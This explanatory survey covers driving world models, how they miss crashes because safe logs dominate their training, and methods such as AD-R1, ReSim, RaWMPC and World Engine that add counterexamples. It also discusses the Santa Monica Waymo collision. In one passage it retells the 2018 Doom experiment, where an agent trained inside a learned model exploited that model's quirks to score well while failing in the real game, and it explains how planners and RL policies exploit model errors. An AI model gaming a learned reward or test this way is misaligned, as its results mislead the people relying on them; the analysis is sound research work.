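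Training on examples of safe responses reduced LatentDriver's collision rate from 78.4 to 23.7 per cent in tests where braking or steering after the hazard appeared could still prevent a collision. The 78.4 per cent figure is for a version that received the same amount of extra training on logs alone. The version trained on safe responses also drove more slowly when there was no hazard, covering 58.4 metres in eight seconds instead of 71.1.

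Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, checked directly for this kind of excessive caution. They put a parked vehicle into reconstructed nuScenes scenes and had a pedestrian walk out from behind it between 1.1 and 2 seconds before a collision. They paired each scene with a version that had the same parked vehicle but no pedestrian.

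LAW, a planner with a latent world model, avoided collisions in 96.7 per cent of its plans, compared with 26.1 per cent for AutoVLA and 39.0 per cent for ReCogDrive. However, it also braked unnecessarily in every twin scene. When it controlled the simulated car, it hit no pedestrians but never got past the parked vehicle. A test without the twin scenes would have ranked LAW far above the other two models.

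After five rounds of training on the generated scenes, those two models reached 57.9 and 76.5 per cent. Most of the gain came from imitating a rule-based expert that slowed down before the parked vehicle whether or not anyone was behind it. The models improved much less at braking once the pedestrian appeared. In effect, they had learned a version of the explicit speed rule. In track trials with a dummy, ReCogDrive got past safely in four of five attempts, up from one. This is a good result for safety, but it doesn't require the models to predict a pedestrian.

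Simulated tests can also be too easy if they contain only what the recording car could see. *DriveE2E* (2025) uses roadside sensors that cover a whole junction. Deleting the vehicles that the ego vehicle's cameras had missed raised the driving score of one planner, VAD, from 62.29 to 64.17. The difference is small, but a simulator built only from a car's own recordings would leave out such vehicles in every test.

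### The Santa Monica collision

On January 23, 2026, an unoccupied driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth and ran across the road between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25-mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph zone. It braked but hit her near its right headlight. She reported minor injuries. The fullest official account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

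This account relies on video from the school and the car. It differs slightly from NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened a separate defect investigation five days after the crash and describes the SUV as double-parked.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The statement doesn't give the assumptions behind that figure. If the car and the human braked equally hard, at 6 m/s², the car would have had to react about a third of a second sooner to account for the difference, which is plausible for a computer.

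A quick reaction doesn't settle whether the car should have approached more slowly. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over a given distance, whatever its starting speed. Since 17² − 6² is about 15.9², a car doing 16 mph that started braking just as hard at the same place would have stopped at almost exactly the point of impact. This calculation is rough because the speeds are rounded, and a slower car would also have arrived later, but it shows how much a small reduction in speed can matter when a child is hidden.

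NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. As of March 2026, NTSB had not determined the probable cause. The two agencies' documents and Waymo's statement don't mention a world model, so there is no basis for attributing the collision to one.

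## What driving world models predict just before a real crash

Researchers can directly test a world model on dashcam videos of real crashes by starting it from a frame just before the impact and checking whether it generates the crash. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, a November 2026 study from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reports such a test on 100 crashes.

### One hundred crashes, four starting points

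The videos come from the validation set of MM-AU, the dashcam accident dataset, and each shows a collision involving the filming car. The researchers started rollouts about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before the annotated moment of impact. Each model received one camera frame and the path the filming car then took, but no information about how other road users would move. It then generated 25 frames, or about four seconds of video at six frames per second.

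The researchers tested Vista, GEM and their own "neutral world model". Reviewers watched the videos in random order, with the models' names hidden, and labelled each "collision" or "no collision". A collision anywhere in the clip counted, even if it came later than the real one. A model's collision recall is the share of pre-crash scenes for which it generates a collision. Its false collision rate is the same share for safe scenes, which the researchers measured on 50 clips from MM-AU and 100 from nuScenes. The ranges in the table are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

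| Model | Collision recall, 0.5 s before impact | False collisions, MM-AU | False collisions, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | 9% (5–16) | 2% (0–10) | At most 1% |
| GEM | 12% (7–20) | 2% (0–10) | At most 1% |
| Neutral world model | 86% (78–91) | 8% (3–19) | At most 1% |

Vista and GEM also had low recall at the three earlier starting points. The difference between them and the neutral world model is far too large to be due to chance. Labelling errors are also unlikely to explain it, since reviewers would have had to mislabel dozens of videos in one model's favour. But the reviewers might have learned to recognise a model by the look of its videos, and the study doesn't report how many reviewers there were or how often they agreed.

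The impact times are less certain. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of road-safety datasets, found errors in MM-AU's annotations, including an accident in which a motorcycle came to rest 46 frames after the annotated end. Some of the predictions meant to start half a second before impact may therefore have started too early or too late. But all three models started from the same frames, so timing errors can't explain the difference between them.

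### Why the last half-second matters

Two seconds before impact, a low recall might even be correct. The researchers picked these scenes because they ended in crashes, and many scenes that look the same two seconds earlier presumably end safely because somebody brakes. With half a second left, braking hardly helps. Suppose two cars are 5 metres apart and closing at 10 m/s. If one of them brakes at 6 m/s² for the whole half-second, with no reaction time, it shortens the distance it travels by only

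½ × 6 × 0.5² = 0.75 metres

and the cars still collide at more than 6 m/s.

The rarity of crashes doesn't justify the low recall either. A crash is extremely unlikely in an average four seconds of driving, but the models were given scenes in which one was about to happen. For most of these scenes, p(crash | past, trajectory) should be close to 1, even though p(crash) is very small. The models may well make this error because they saw few crashes in training, but a well-calibrated model would still predict most of these collisions.

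The neutral world model predicted most of the crashes from a single frame, but the path it was given may have helped. The path consists of four positions, about 0.8, 1.7, 2.5 and 3.3 seconds after the rollout starts. When the rollout starts half a second before impact, all four come after the impact, so they can reflect how the crash stopped the car or pushed it aside. A model trained on thousands of crash clips could learn that such paths go with collisions. A planner's proposed path contains no such clue, so the model's recall could be lower in use than in this test. The researchers smoothed the paths, which weakens the clue but also makes a sudden stop look more like ordinary braking. Vista and GEM, which learned mostly from ordinary driving, may have treated it that way.

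### How the rollouts avoided the collision

The reviewers also recorded how each collision-free rollout from the half-second start avoided the crash. For both Vista and GEM, the ego vehicle most often left its commanded path, for example by slowing or stopping. In one scene, a van crosses in front of the filming car, and in GEM's rollout the car stops before it reaches the van. This suggests that the model has learned that drivers brake for obstacles, and that this pattern overrides the command. A planner using the model to test what happens if the car keeps driving would then be scoring a rollout in which the car stops.

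Poor control, meaning that the model doesn't closely follow the path it is given, could produce some of the same videos. Hassan and colleagues found that giving GEM the ego path reduced the error in its generated motion on nuScenes only from 3.24 to 3.07, because the car's motion is obvious in most short clips even without it. On 50 clips with several possible routes, the error fell from 3.59 to 2.85. Gao and colleagues report that Vista's path error on nuScenes is 1.56 with one starting frame and 0.84 with three, and the crash test provided only one. The study doesn't compare path errors in the crash scenes with those in the safe scenes, which would help to show how much of the problem is poor control and how much is a learned tendency to brake.

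In another common outcome, the gap between the vehicles stops closing. In a rear-end crash, Vista predicts that the car ahead will start moving at the same speed as the ego vehicle. Driving logs contain many examples of one car following another at a steady distance, so the model may be copying that pattern. *Ctrl-Crash* (Gosselin, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar failure in Ctrl-V, a generator without crash training. Even when Ctrl-V was given a sequence of boxes that traced a rear-end crash, the lead car in its video kept its distance. The reviewers' label for this outcome also covers videos that freeze or fall apart, which may only indicate poor video quality. This label and departures from the commanded path together account for nearly two-thirds of the 100 scenes for each model.

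In most of the remaining collision-free rollouts, the other road user either changes course or disappears. In GEM's rollout, for example, the lead car accelerates away, which avoids the rear-end crash. These rollouts come closest to showing a laundered assumption, here that other people get out of the way. The assumption is hard to spot because the video looks like normal traffic. Gao and colleagues present one such case as evidence that Vista can predict the results of abnormal actions. When they force the ego vehicle forward at a crossroads, a passing car stops and waits. Not all drivers would stop, so a single video can't show whether the model assigns the right probability to stopping.

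Vista avoids the side collision by making the van vanish. The model may have learned to clear the space in front of the ego vehicle to fit its path, because in safe logs that space is always empty by the time the vehicle gets there. Imitation of drivers can't explain the result, since no driver in the logs made a vehicle vanish. Yan and colleagues found the same fault in models that predict occupancy grids. Gosselin and colleagues also saw it in an early Cosmos model, even though they gave it nine frames and prompted it to generate a crash. As the ego vehicle approached a car turning across its path, the car shrank until it had almost disappeared.

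### What the researchers changed

The neutral world model starts from Stable Video Diffusion, as Vista and GEM do, so a newer base model can't explain its higher recall. The researchers trained it on 7,700 clips from nuScenes and 7,939 from MM-AU, most of them crashes, and repeated the clips with turns five times to balance the manoeuvres. They first trained the main network to reconstruct these videos. Then they froze it and trained an added module that receives the ego path and, optionally, boxes around other road users. In this second stage they used a weighted loss:

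L = E[ λ Σ W (ẑ − z)² ], with W = 1 + qA

Here z is the compressed real video, ẑ is the model's reconstruction of it from a noisy version, and λ depends on the amount of noise. The sum runs over all parts of the compressed video. A is large where there are other road users and small elsewhere. q is 1 in frames where the model receives the boxes and 0 in the others, so errors on other road users count for more only when the model already has their positions.

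This detail suggests that the crash clips did more than the weighted loss to improve prediction. The model receives no boxes in the crash test, and in training the weighted loss added no weight to frames without boxes. The main network had already learned from the crash clips under an ordinary loss. But neither the study nor its supplement separates the two effects, because the only comparison without the weighted loss tests rendering, not prediction.

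GEM's training data complicates the explanation because it included some crashes. Hassan and colleagues list about 20 hours of accident-focused footage among their sources, which is about 0.6 per cent of GEM's driving data. The neutral world model's crash clips total only about seven hours but make up 41 per cent of its training samples. A small proportion of crashes was apparently not enough to remove the bias. MM-AU draws on the same two collections that supplied GEM's accident footage, according to *Abductive Ego-View Accident Video Understanding for Safe Driving Perception* (2024), which introduced the dataset. GEM may therefore have trained on some of the test videos, which makes its recall of 12 per cent look worse.

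The neutral world model had a different advantage, because its training and test videos came from the same dataset and went through the same processing. Testing it on crash videos from another dataset would show how much this matters. Gosselin and colleagues have published a separate set of Russian crash videos that would suit this test.

Their filters, which the Wisconsin researchers adopted for quality control, also remove accidents involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, to avoid teaching a model to generate gruesome scenes. If the Wisconsin researchers used all of these filters, the 86 per cent figure applies almost entirely to crashes between vehicles.

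### Safe scenes that were too easy

The neutral world model generated crashes on 4 of the 50 safe MM-AU clips, so it clearly responds to what is happening in the scene and hasn't merely learned to associate dashcam video with crashes. But these clips come from the earliest part of each accident video, before anything unusual happened, so they contain few, if any, near misses, in which a conflict develops and somebody resolves it.

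This matters because nearly every serious conflict in the model's MM-AU training data ends in a crash. The model could have learned the opposite bias, expecting a collision whenever it sees a conflict, and still have passed this test. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) shows that a driving world model can err in that direction. Its model was trained on an agent's own recorded driving. When the researchers replayed 512 recorded action sequences in the model, it overestimated how often they led to failures such as collisions and leaving the road.

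Even a false collision rate of 1 per cent would be high for a car that plans continuously. An hour contains 900 four-second periods, so the model would predict about nine false collisions an hour in ordinary traffic. An average US car has roughly one police-reported crash in 10,000 hours. With only 100 clips, one false collision is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 5 per cent.

Generating many rollouts of one scene wouldn't reveal the probability the model has learned for each outcome, either. During generation, the program amplifies the difference between the model's output and that of the original Stable Video Diffusion, by a factor that rises from 1 in the first frame to 9 in the last. Such amplification is standard and makes the video follow its inputs more closely, but it also changes how often each outcome appears.

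### Choosing between two plans

The researchers then tested whether better crash prediction leads to better choices between paths. They selected 200 NAVSIM scenes in which one of two driving policies, ExploreVLA and AutoVLA, proposed a path that scored above 0.9 on the PDMS and the other proposed one that scored below 0.2. Each policy had the better path in half of the scenes. The world model generated one rollout for each path, and a program scored the rollouts. If a detected road user came within about half a metre of the ego vehicle, the program cut the score by at least half, and by more the earlier this happened. It also rewarded clearance, comfort and suitable progress.

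The paths chosen with Vista's rollouts had an average PDMS of 0.637, and those chosen with the neutral world model's had 0.783. Always choosing the better path would give 0.959, and choosing at random would give between 0.48 and 0.58. These figures imply that Vista's rollouts led to the better path in roughly 58 to 66 per cent of scenes, and the neutral world model's in roughly 77 to 82 per cent.

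The clue in the crash paths can't have caused this substantial improvement, because the policies proposed these paths themselves. General caution might account for part of it, because the program favours slower paths whenever the world model predicts a conflict ahead, and the study doesn't compare the program with a simple rule such as always choosing the slower path. The score also has no term for leaving the road, and leaving the road is enough to give a PDMS of 0, so some of the remaining errors may not come from the world model.

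The trials with a real vehicle do test for excessive caution. In February and March 2026, an operator drove an electric Ford van at low speed while somebody pulled a pedestrian dummy on a cart across its path. The researchers took ten frames from each of six trials, five before the dummy began to cross and five while the operator was braking for it. For each frame, the program chose whether to drive on or brake, and its choice counted as correct if it matched what the operator did.

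| Rollouts from | Correct before the crossing | Correct during the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 30 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Neutral world model | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

A program that always braked would get every frame before the crossing wrong. The neutral world model avoided that without any training on this vehicle's camera. In one crossing, driving on scored 0.06 and braking scored 0.98 in its rollouts, compared with 0.75 and 0.59 in Vista's. In another example, the dummy in Vista's rollout stayed at about the same distance however far the van drove, as the lead car did in the rear-end crash. However, the 60 frames come from only six approaches, so they are much weaker evidence than 60 separate events. The model also didn't control the van, because it generates rollouts far too slowly.

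In half of the trials the dummy came out from behind a parked vehicle, much like the second car in the running example. The neutral world model only had to choose braking once the dummy had started to cross. Its three errors all came in the last frame before the crossing began, when it chose to brake while the operator was still driving on. Braking early is arguably better when a pedestrian is about to step out, but the test counts it as a mistake. The trials therefore show that the model responds to a visible pedestrian, but anticipating a hidden one can't improve its score.

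### Poor video as a rival explanation

Vista and GEM might have predicted the collisions but failed to render them. Gosselin and colleagues show generated cars blurring, changing shape or fading at the moment of impact, and a reviewer could easily label such a video "no collision". The crash clips also had a lower frame rate than the ten-frames-a-second clips the two models were trained on, and the supplement doesn't describe any correction for this. Without one, the commanded motion would be about 1.7 times too fast for the models, although in a rear-end scene that should make a collision more likely.

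Several results count against poor video quality as the main cause. Reviewers can recognise the most common outcome, an ego vehicle that slows or stops, only if the video is reasonably coherent. On safe clips, the neutral world model matched or beat the other two on three standard measures of video quality, but the study doesn't report those measures for the crash scenes. The dummy trials are more informative because the program checks only whether the gap closes and doesn't need a realistic image of an impact. Vista still led to the wrong choice in 21 of the 30 frames during the crossing.

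The age of the two models is a more serious limit on the study's claim about "existing world models". Both date from 2024, and the researchers didn't test any of the large commercial systems. In 2025, Gosselin and colleagues found that the early Cosmos model and OpenAI's Sora also failed to generate believable crashes, but their test relied on written prompts and a few selected examples. Other researchers could run the same 100 scenes through a version of Cosmos 3 that accepts an ego path.

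## Choosing and training driving behaviour with a world model

A world model that predicts 86 per cent of crashes misses the other 14 per cent, and a planner that searches for the best plan tends to pick a plan whose crash the model misses. Suppose every unsafe plan is faster than any safe one, so an unsafe plan gets the highest score whenever its crash is missing from the rollout. With one unsafe plan among the candidates, the car follows it 14 per cent of the time. With n unsafe candidates and independent errors, the chance that the car follows an unsafe plan is

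1 − 0.86ⁿ

which is 53 per cent for five candidates and 78 per cent for ten. To bring the figure for ten candidates down to 1 per cent, the model could miss only one crash in a thousand.

### How search finds a model's errors

The risk is lower than this for most planners, because a good policy proposes few unsafe plans and a model's errors are rarely independent. If the model leaves out the second car in every full-speed pass of the van, ten such passes carry no more risk than one, so the figure stays at 14 per cent.

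Running more rollouts can catch a crash that is missing from one rollout by chance, but not a crash that the model never generates. In the first case, the planner can draw two rollouts for each candidate and reject any plan that crashes in either. The model then misses about 2 per cent of crashes, and the figure for ten candidates falls from 78 to 18 per cent.

Reinforcement learning tries many more trajectories than a planner in a moving car. If an error makes one trajectory in a thousand look better than it is, 5,000 attempts will almost certainly include such a trajectory. Training then makes the policy more likely to repeat it.

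David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber gave an early demonstration in their 2018 paper *World Models*, which is unrelated to the 2026 survey of the same name. Their agent played a version of the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs across a room. Its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a world model on 10,000 games played at random, then trained the agent entirely inside that model. The agent found ways of moving that kept the model's monsters from firing, or that put out fireballs as they formed, neither of which works in the real game.

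A setting called temperature controls how random the model's predictions are. At the lowest temperature, the model almost always generated the most likely next moment, so the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. The agent scored 2,086 in the model but 193 in the real game, slightly less than the 210 scored by random play. The best real score, 1,092, came from training at a higher temperature, which made the fireballs move more erratically than in the real game. The agent scored only 918 in that version of the model. At an even higher temperature, the real score fell to 753 because the model had become too difficult to learn from.

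The agent also received the model's internal state as an input, which made it easier to exploit the model. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case and says the agent "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network". The training games came from random play, not from experts who avoided danger, so a search can exploit a model even without survivorship bias. In driving, that bias makes errors that reward speed especially common. Extra randomness is also a poor remedy in driving, because it would make every road user erratic and would produce the second car only if the model already gave that car some probability.

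### Penalising uncertain predictions

The usual remedy is pessimism, which means lowering the reward for actions whose outcome the model is unsure about. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the reward r with

r̃ = r − λu

where u is an estimate of the model's error for a given state and action, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Their argument starts from the return, which is the total reward over time, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before. A policy's return in the model differs from its real return because the model predicts some next states wrongly. Each wrong prediction costs at most the difference in value between the predicted state and the real one. If no single reward is larger than r_max, no state can be worth more than r_max/(1 − γ), so a limit on the error in the predicted probabilities also limits the loss of reward. Setting λ = γ r_max/(1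 − γ) gives

real return ≥ return in the model with reward r̃

A policy that does well in the penalised model will therefore do at least as well in reality. But this λ penalises error very heavily. If γ is 0.99, λ is 99 times the largest reward a step can earn, so an error estimate of 0.01 almost cancels that reward.

The guarantee holds only if u is never smaller than the real error. Nobody knows the real error, so Yu and colleagues estimate it from the variance that the learned model predicts. A common way to do this, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to train several models on the same data and measure how much they disagree. MOReL, another method from 2020, ends the simulated episode when uncertainty passes a threshold. Yu and colleagues argue that their softer penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar situations.

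Pessimism also discourages good actions that are rare in the data. Steering onto an empty hard shoulder may be the best way to avoid a crash, but few logs contain an example, so the models may disagree about what happens next. Yu and colleagues wanted their method to be able to choose actions outside the data because recorded behaviour is usually not the best possible.

A more serious problem arises when the model is confidently wrong. In the earlier PDMS example, the fast pass of the van scored 1.00 and the careful one 0.83, so the careful pass wins only if the fast one's penalty is at least 0.17 larger. Suppose engineers train five models on a million approaches from the busier street. All five will learn the rate in the logs, where a car pulls out in about 0.11 per cent of full-speed passes, although the real risk for a car made to pass is 2 per cent. Because the models will hardly disagree,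 the penalty will be close to zero. Disagreement can reveal where data are scarce, but not an error that every model learned from the same plentiful data. Pessimism is therefore more useful against actions that nobody took than against those that careful drivers took often.

An outcome's uncertainty also doesn't always reflect its danger. In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) simulated a robot crossing a ten-metre-square arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, using a planner that compared 50 sequences of actions at a time. The robot collided in 26 per cent of 200 episodes without a penalty, and in 34 per cent with a strong penalty on disagreement between models. That difference is only 16 episodes and could be chance, but a working penalty should have reduced collisions. The models' uncertainty had almost no correlation with how close the robot was to a collision (0.11).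 According to Wang, the penalty steered the robot towards predictable places, some of them close to obstacles.

Penalising closeness to obstacles worked much better, cutting collisions to 1 per cent. A small network trained on records of past collisions cut them to 14 per cent. Wang limits the claim about uncertainty to settings where the robot can't detect everything and a small change of path can cause a crash, and has not tested camera images. Driving past a stopped van is one such setting. But a closeness penalty can't help the vehicle avoid a car that is missing from the predicted scene, and the small network needed examples of collisions to learn from.

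### Crashes made from safe recordings

A counterexample is a training or test case in which a usually safe action has a bad outcome. Developers can take counterexamples from real accident video or make their own. Yan and colleagues make their own in AD-R1, a method for improving driving policies inside a world model that predicts occupancy grids. They call the tendency to predict a safe outcome for an unsafe trajectory "optimistic bias". Besides the vanishing pedestrian described earlier, they give the example of a car sent across a lawn, where the model may turn the grass into asphalt.

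Their program starts with a safe nuScenes recording and picks a target for the ego vehicle to hit or reach. The target can be a place just off the road, a fixed object such as a wall, or the position another road user would reach at constant speed. The program then blends two paths:

position at step k = (1 − w) × (position if the car carries on) + w × (position on a straight line to the target)

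where w = (k/K)² and K is the number of steps. Over three seconds, w is only 0.25 at the halfway point and reaches 1 at the end, so the car seems to drift into the obstacle. Finally, the program takes the recorded future of the scene and recalculates it from the ego vehicle's new position. Nothing else in the recording changes. Other road users don't brake or swerve, and vehicles don't deform or bounce apart when they touch. The two simply overlap in the grid.

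The team made 1,800 such clips, of which 40 per cent show collisions with moving road users, 30 per cent collisions with fixed objects and 30 per cent cars leaving the road. The synthetic clips supplied 20 per cent of the training samples, and real recordings supplied the rest. Yan and colleagues also tried an even split. It barely improved predictions of danger and made predictions of the whole scene slightly worse, which they attribute to the simplified physics of the synthetic clips. The PDMS of the resulting policy also fell, from 89.8 to 87.4.

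They also changed the model. One addition gives more weight to the part of the scene along the commanded path, which makes it harder for the model to ignore an obstacle there. Another penalises the distance between the ego vehicle's position in the predicted grid and its commanded position. This addresses the most common failure of Vista and GEM, where the ego vehicle left its commanded path.

To measure the bias, the team built the Risk Foreseeing Benchmark, a separate set of 450 clips with unsafe trajectories. The scores measure overlap, which is the volume that the predicted and correct objects share divided by the volume that either fills.

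| Model | Whole scene | Around the ego path | Other road users |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOME | 21.0% | 14.2% | 8.8% |
| I²-World | 30.9% | 21.4% | 14.2% |
| AD-R1's model | 40.2% | 45.9% | 25.1% |

DOME and I²-World learned only from safe data. AD-R1's model, which builds on I²-World, has more than twice their overlap around the ego path, so it keeps far more of the obstacles in place. But its training clips were made by the same kind of procedure as the test clips, and the other two models had never seen such clips. A model also scores higher on the benchmark if it predicts that other road users carry on exactly as recorded, which real people facing an oncoming car often don't do. The benchmark measures overlap rather than how often the model predicts a collision, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the collision recall of 86 per cent on real crash videos.

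The reinforcement learning begins with a policy that already imitates human drivers. For each scene, the policy proposes a group of trajectories, and the world model predicts what follows each one. A program then calculates a reward, with large penalties for collisions and for leaving the road and small bonuses for progress and suitable speed. The training compares each reward rᵢ with the rest of its group:

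Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Trajectories with a positive A become more likely and those with a negative A less likely. A second term keeps the policy close to its original behaviour.

An invented example shows why an optimistic model is so damaging here. A group of eight trajectories past the van contains four fast ones with a reward of 10 and four slow ones with a reward of 9. The mean is 9.5 and the standard deviation 0.5, so the fast trajectories get an A of +1 and the slow ones −1. If the model correctly predicts that the fast trajectories crash, at a penalty of 20, their reward falls to −10. The mean is then −0.5 and the standard deviation 9.5, so the fast trajectories get −1 and the slow ones +1. Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, a missed crash pushes the policy towards speed as strongly as a predicted crash would have pushed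 it away, even though the fast trajectories earned only one point more than the slow ones.

The results on NAVSIM are consistent with this. Yan and colleagues started from DiffusionDrive, a planner with a PDMS of 88.1. Training it against the ordinary I²-World model lowered the score to 85.3. Adding the synthetic counterexamples raised it to 89.1, changes to the model raised it to 89.3, and a more detailed reward raised it to 89.8. So the counterexamples account for most of the difference between a world model that harms the planner and one that improves it. However, it is unclear which ordinary model produced the 85.3, because the supplement pairs that score with benchmark scores that belong to DOME.

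Safety improved less than the gain in PDMS suggests. The collision rate fell only from 1.8 to 1.6 per cent. The score for staying on the road rose from 96.2 to 97.5 and the progress score from 82.2 to 84.8, while the time-to-collision score hardly changed. The PDMS of a second planner, ReCogDrive, rose from 86.5 to 91.9, but ReCogDrive's original reinforcement learning had already raised it to 90.8, so AD-R1's advantage over existing methods is 1.1 points. As the planner without cameras showed, such a small difference is weak evidence of how a policy handles other road users. The other cars in NAVSIM also repeat their recorded motion, as they do in AD-R1's synthetic clips, so the benchmark can't detect any harm from training on such motion.

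The program can steer the ego vehicle into the van or into a second car in the recording, but it can't add a car that nobody recorded.

### Crashing in a simulator

A conventional simulator such as CARLA lets developers record the results of dangerous actions without hurting anyone. The randomly driven clips that Yang and colleagues added to ReSim's training data have an advantage over AD-R1's planned collisions. The random choices don't depend on the scene, so a model can't infer from them whether the street is clear or blocked.

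Earlier results showed that these clips help the model follow a commanded path, and the team also tested whether they help in choosing one. They trained a second network to estimate a reward from video, using the penalties CARLA gives for collisions, driving too slowly and other faults. They took 300 NAVSIM scenes in which one of two policies succeeded and the other failed. On their own, the policies had average PDMS scores of 47.7 and 47.2. Choosing between their trajectories with ReSim's predictions raised the average to 74.1, compared with 69.7 when ReSim had trained without the simulated clips and 59.2 when Vista supplied the predictions. Perfect choices would have scored 94.2. The simulated clips therefore contributed 4.4 points, and most of the advantage over Vista came from other differences between the models.

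Nearly every crash in ReSim's training data looks like computer graphics, and nearly every real-looking street stays safe, so a model could learn that crashes happen only in graphics. Human raters preferred ReSim's videos of dangerous driving in real scenes, which suggests that it learned more than this, but testing it on real crash recordings would show whether it did. The road users in the simulated clips also follow CARLA's rules, so the clips can teach a model what happens when a car leaves the road or hits a wall, but not how a surprised person behaves. Nobody has yet shown that a policy can learn safely inside ReSim, and Yang and colleagues leave that to future work.

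Sun, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware World Model Predictive Control for Generalizable End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, use a world model to help decide which risks to take during training. Their system, RaWMPC, does not imitate an expert driver. At each training step it samples 50 action sequences, predicts the cost of each, and carries one out in a simulator. At first it chooses at random. By the end, 30 per cent of the time it picks one of the five sequences with the highest predicted cost, and otherwise it picks one of the five with the lowest. The world model learns from what actually happens in the simulator.

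Trying the actions that the model rates worst supplies the crashes that safe logs lack. It also exposes false alarms, when the predicted crash doesn't happen. Trying the actions it rates best is just as important, because this corrects optimistic bias. If the model misses a crash, it rates the dangerous plan well, so the system is likely to try that plan, crash in the simulator and learn from the mistake. A planner trained on fixed logs never gets this correction.

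RaWMPC completed 70.5 per cent of the routes on Bench2Drive. It completed 61.7 per cent without the deliberately risky choices and 46.8 per cent with purely random choices. Starting from a small amount of recorded safe driving helped slightly, but when safe logs made up 30 per cent of the training data, the result fell to 68.5 per cent. Sun and colleagues explain that those logs take the place of dangerous experience. The drop is small, but it is consistent with survivorship bias.

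RaWMPC normally uses its world model to choose among ten proposals. When the researchers instead used reinforcement learning to train a policy in the model, the policy completed only 51.9 per cent of routes. It may have learned to exploit errors in the model, although the researchers didn't test for this.

RaWMPC's model tends to predict too many collisions. It predicts 99 per cent of pedestrian collisions, but only 52 per cent of the pedestrian collisions it predicts actually happen. For collisions with vehicles, the figures are 84 and 62 per cent. Sun and colleagues accept these false alarms for the sake of safety. But the planner may still take risks, because its choices also depend on the cost function. Theirs gives a collision a weight of 30 and subtracts progress, so, if they measure distance in metres, a 1 in 500 chance of collision carries the same penalty as losing 6 centimetres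 of progress. With these weights, a planner would still pass the van at full speed even if its model were perfectly calibrated.

On NAVSIM, RaWMPC scored 91.3. The researchers leave the transfer from simulated to real driving for future work, and one of their tests suggests that it could be difficult. In simulated rain, the system completed 15.0 per cent of routes after training in both sun and rain, but 10.8 per cent after training only in sun. It still did better than the three other planners compared. However, going from sun to rain in the same simulator is a much smaller change than going from a simulator to a real street.

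### Changing what other drivers do

*World Engine* describes a system that reconstructs real streets and changes how the other road users behave. Its developers first run an existing policy against recorded traffic to find scenes where its planned path hits something or leaves the road. They found 5,340 in the public nuPlan dataset. They rebuild each scene by 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a place as a cloud of small coloured blobs and can show it from new viewpoints. Each vehicle has its own set of blobs, so the developers can move it. A separate traffic model generates new paths for the other road users, and the developers can steer these paths towards a cut-in or a near collision. One recorded scene can produce hundreds of versions. Reinforcement learning then improves the policy, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

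The table gives results for 288 difficult scenes, each lasting four seconds. A run succeeds if the car neither collides nor leaves the road.

| Data for the extra training | Success | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| Ordinary logs | 69.6% | 51.0 | 60.2 |
| Logs of difficult scenes | 73.4% | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| Fixed replays of synthetic difficult scenes | 87.2% | 32.5 | 63.2 |
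| Interactive scenes without the traffic model | 78.0% | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| Full system | 88.9% | 47.7 | 70.1 |

Training on ordinary logs made the policy faster and slightly less safe. Training on fixed replays greatly reduced failures, but progress fell by almost a third, so the policy had probably learned to hold back. The full system cut failures from 76 to 32 without losing progress. This is the best evidence in this group that a policy can learn more than general caution from counterexamples. However, the test runs in the developers' own simulator, so any unrealistic behaviour there could affect both training and testing. The developers estimate that ordinary training would need ten to fourteen times as much data for a similar gain, but they extrapolate this from an experiment in which data grew only eightfold.

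The developers then applied the method to Huawei's production system, which had already learned from more than 80,000 hours of driving. They mixed a million generated clips with five million ordinary ones. In Huawei's simulated tests, collisions with cars cutting in fell by 45.5 per cent, collisions at junctions by 24.1 per cent and collisions with pedestrians and cyclists by 15.8 per cent. In almost 11,000 common cases, collisions with moving road users also fell by 13.2 per cent. These are large improvements for a system that was already good, but the figures are relative and the paper doesn't give the number of collisions.

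After the extra training, a Huawei test car drove about 200 kilometres in Shanghai without an intervention, while the original policy needed one. AD-R1, ReSim and RaWMPC have no comparable trial on public roads. Two hundred kilometres is too little driving to show a difference. If interventions happen once in 200 kilometres on average, a car will complete that distance without one 37 per cent of the time. The incident is more informative. When another car began to merge in front of the test car, the test car tried to accelerate, and the other driver avoided a collision by abandoning the lane change. A driving log would show this as another conflict that ended safely because somebody gave way.

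*World Engine* describes two limits that matter for the van example. The method finds only kinds of failure that the logs already contain, so it can't produce variations of a car coming out from behind a van unless someone has recorded that happening. The images also get worse as the ego vehicle moves away from its recorded path, as it would in a wide or sudden swerve around the second car. The traffic model also doesn't yet capture all real interactions, particularly those with pedestrians and cyclists.

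### Assumptions inside invented crashes

Each method replaces some of the caution in driving logs with an assumption that its developers chose.

| System | Source of the danger | Behaviour of other road users | What the data can't teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD-R1 | A program steers a recorded car into something | They repeat their recorded motion | How people react, or what happens after contact |
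| ReSim | A simulated car drives at random | They follow the simulator's rules | How real people respond to danger |
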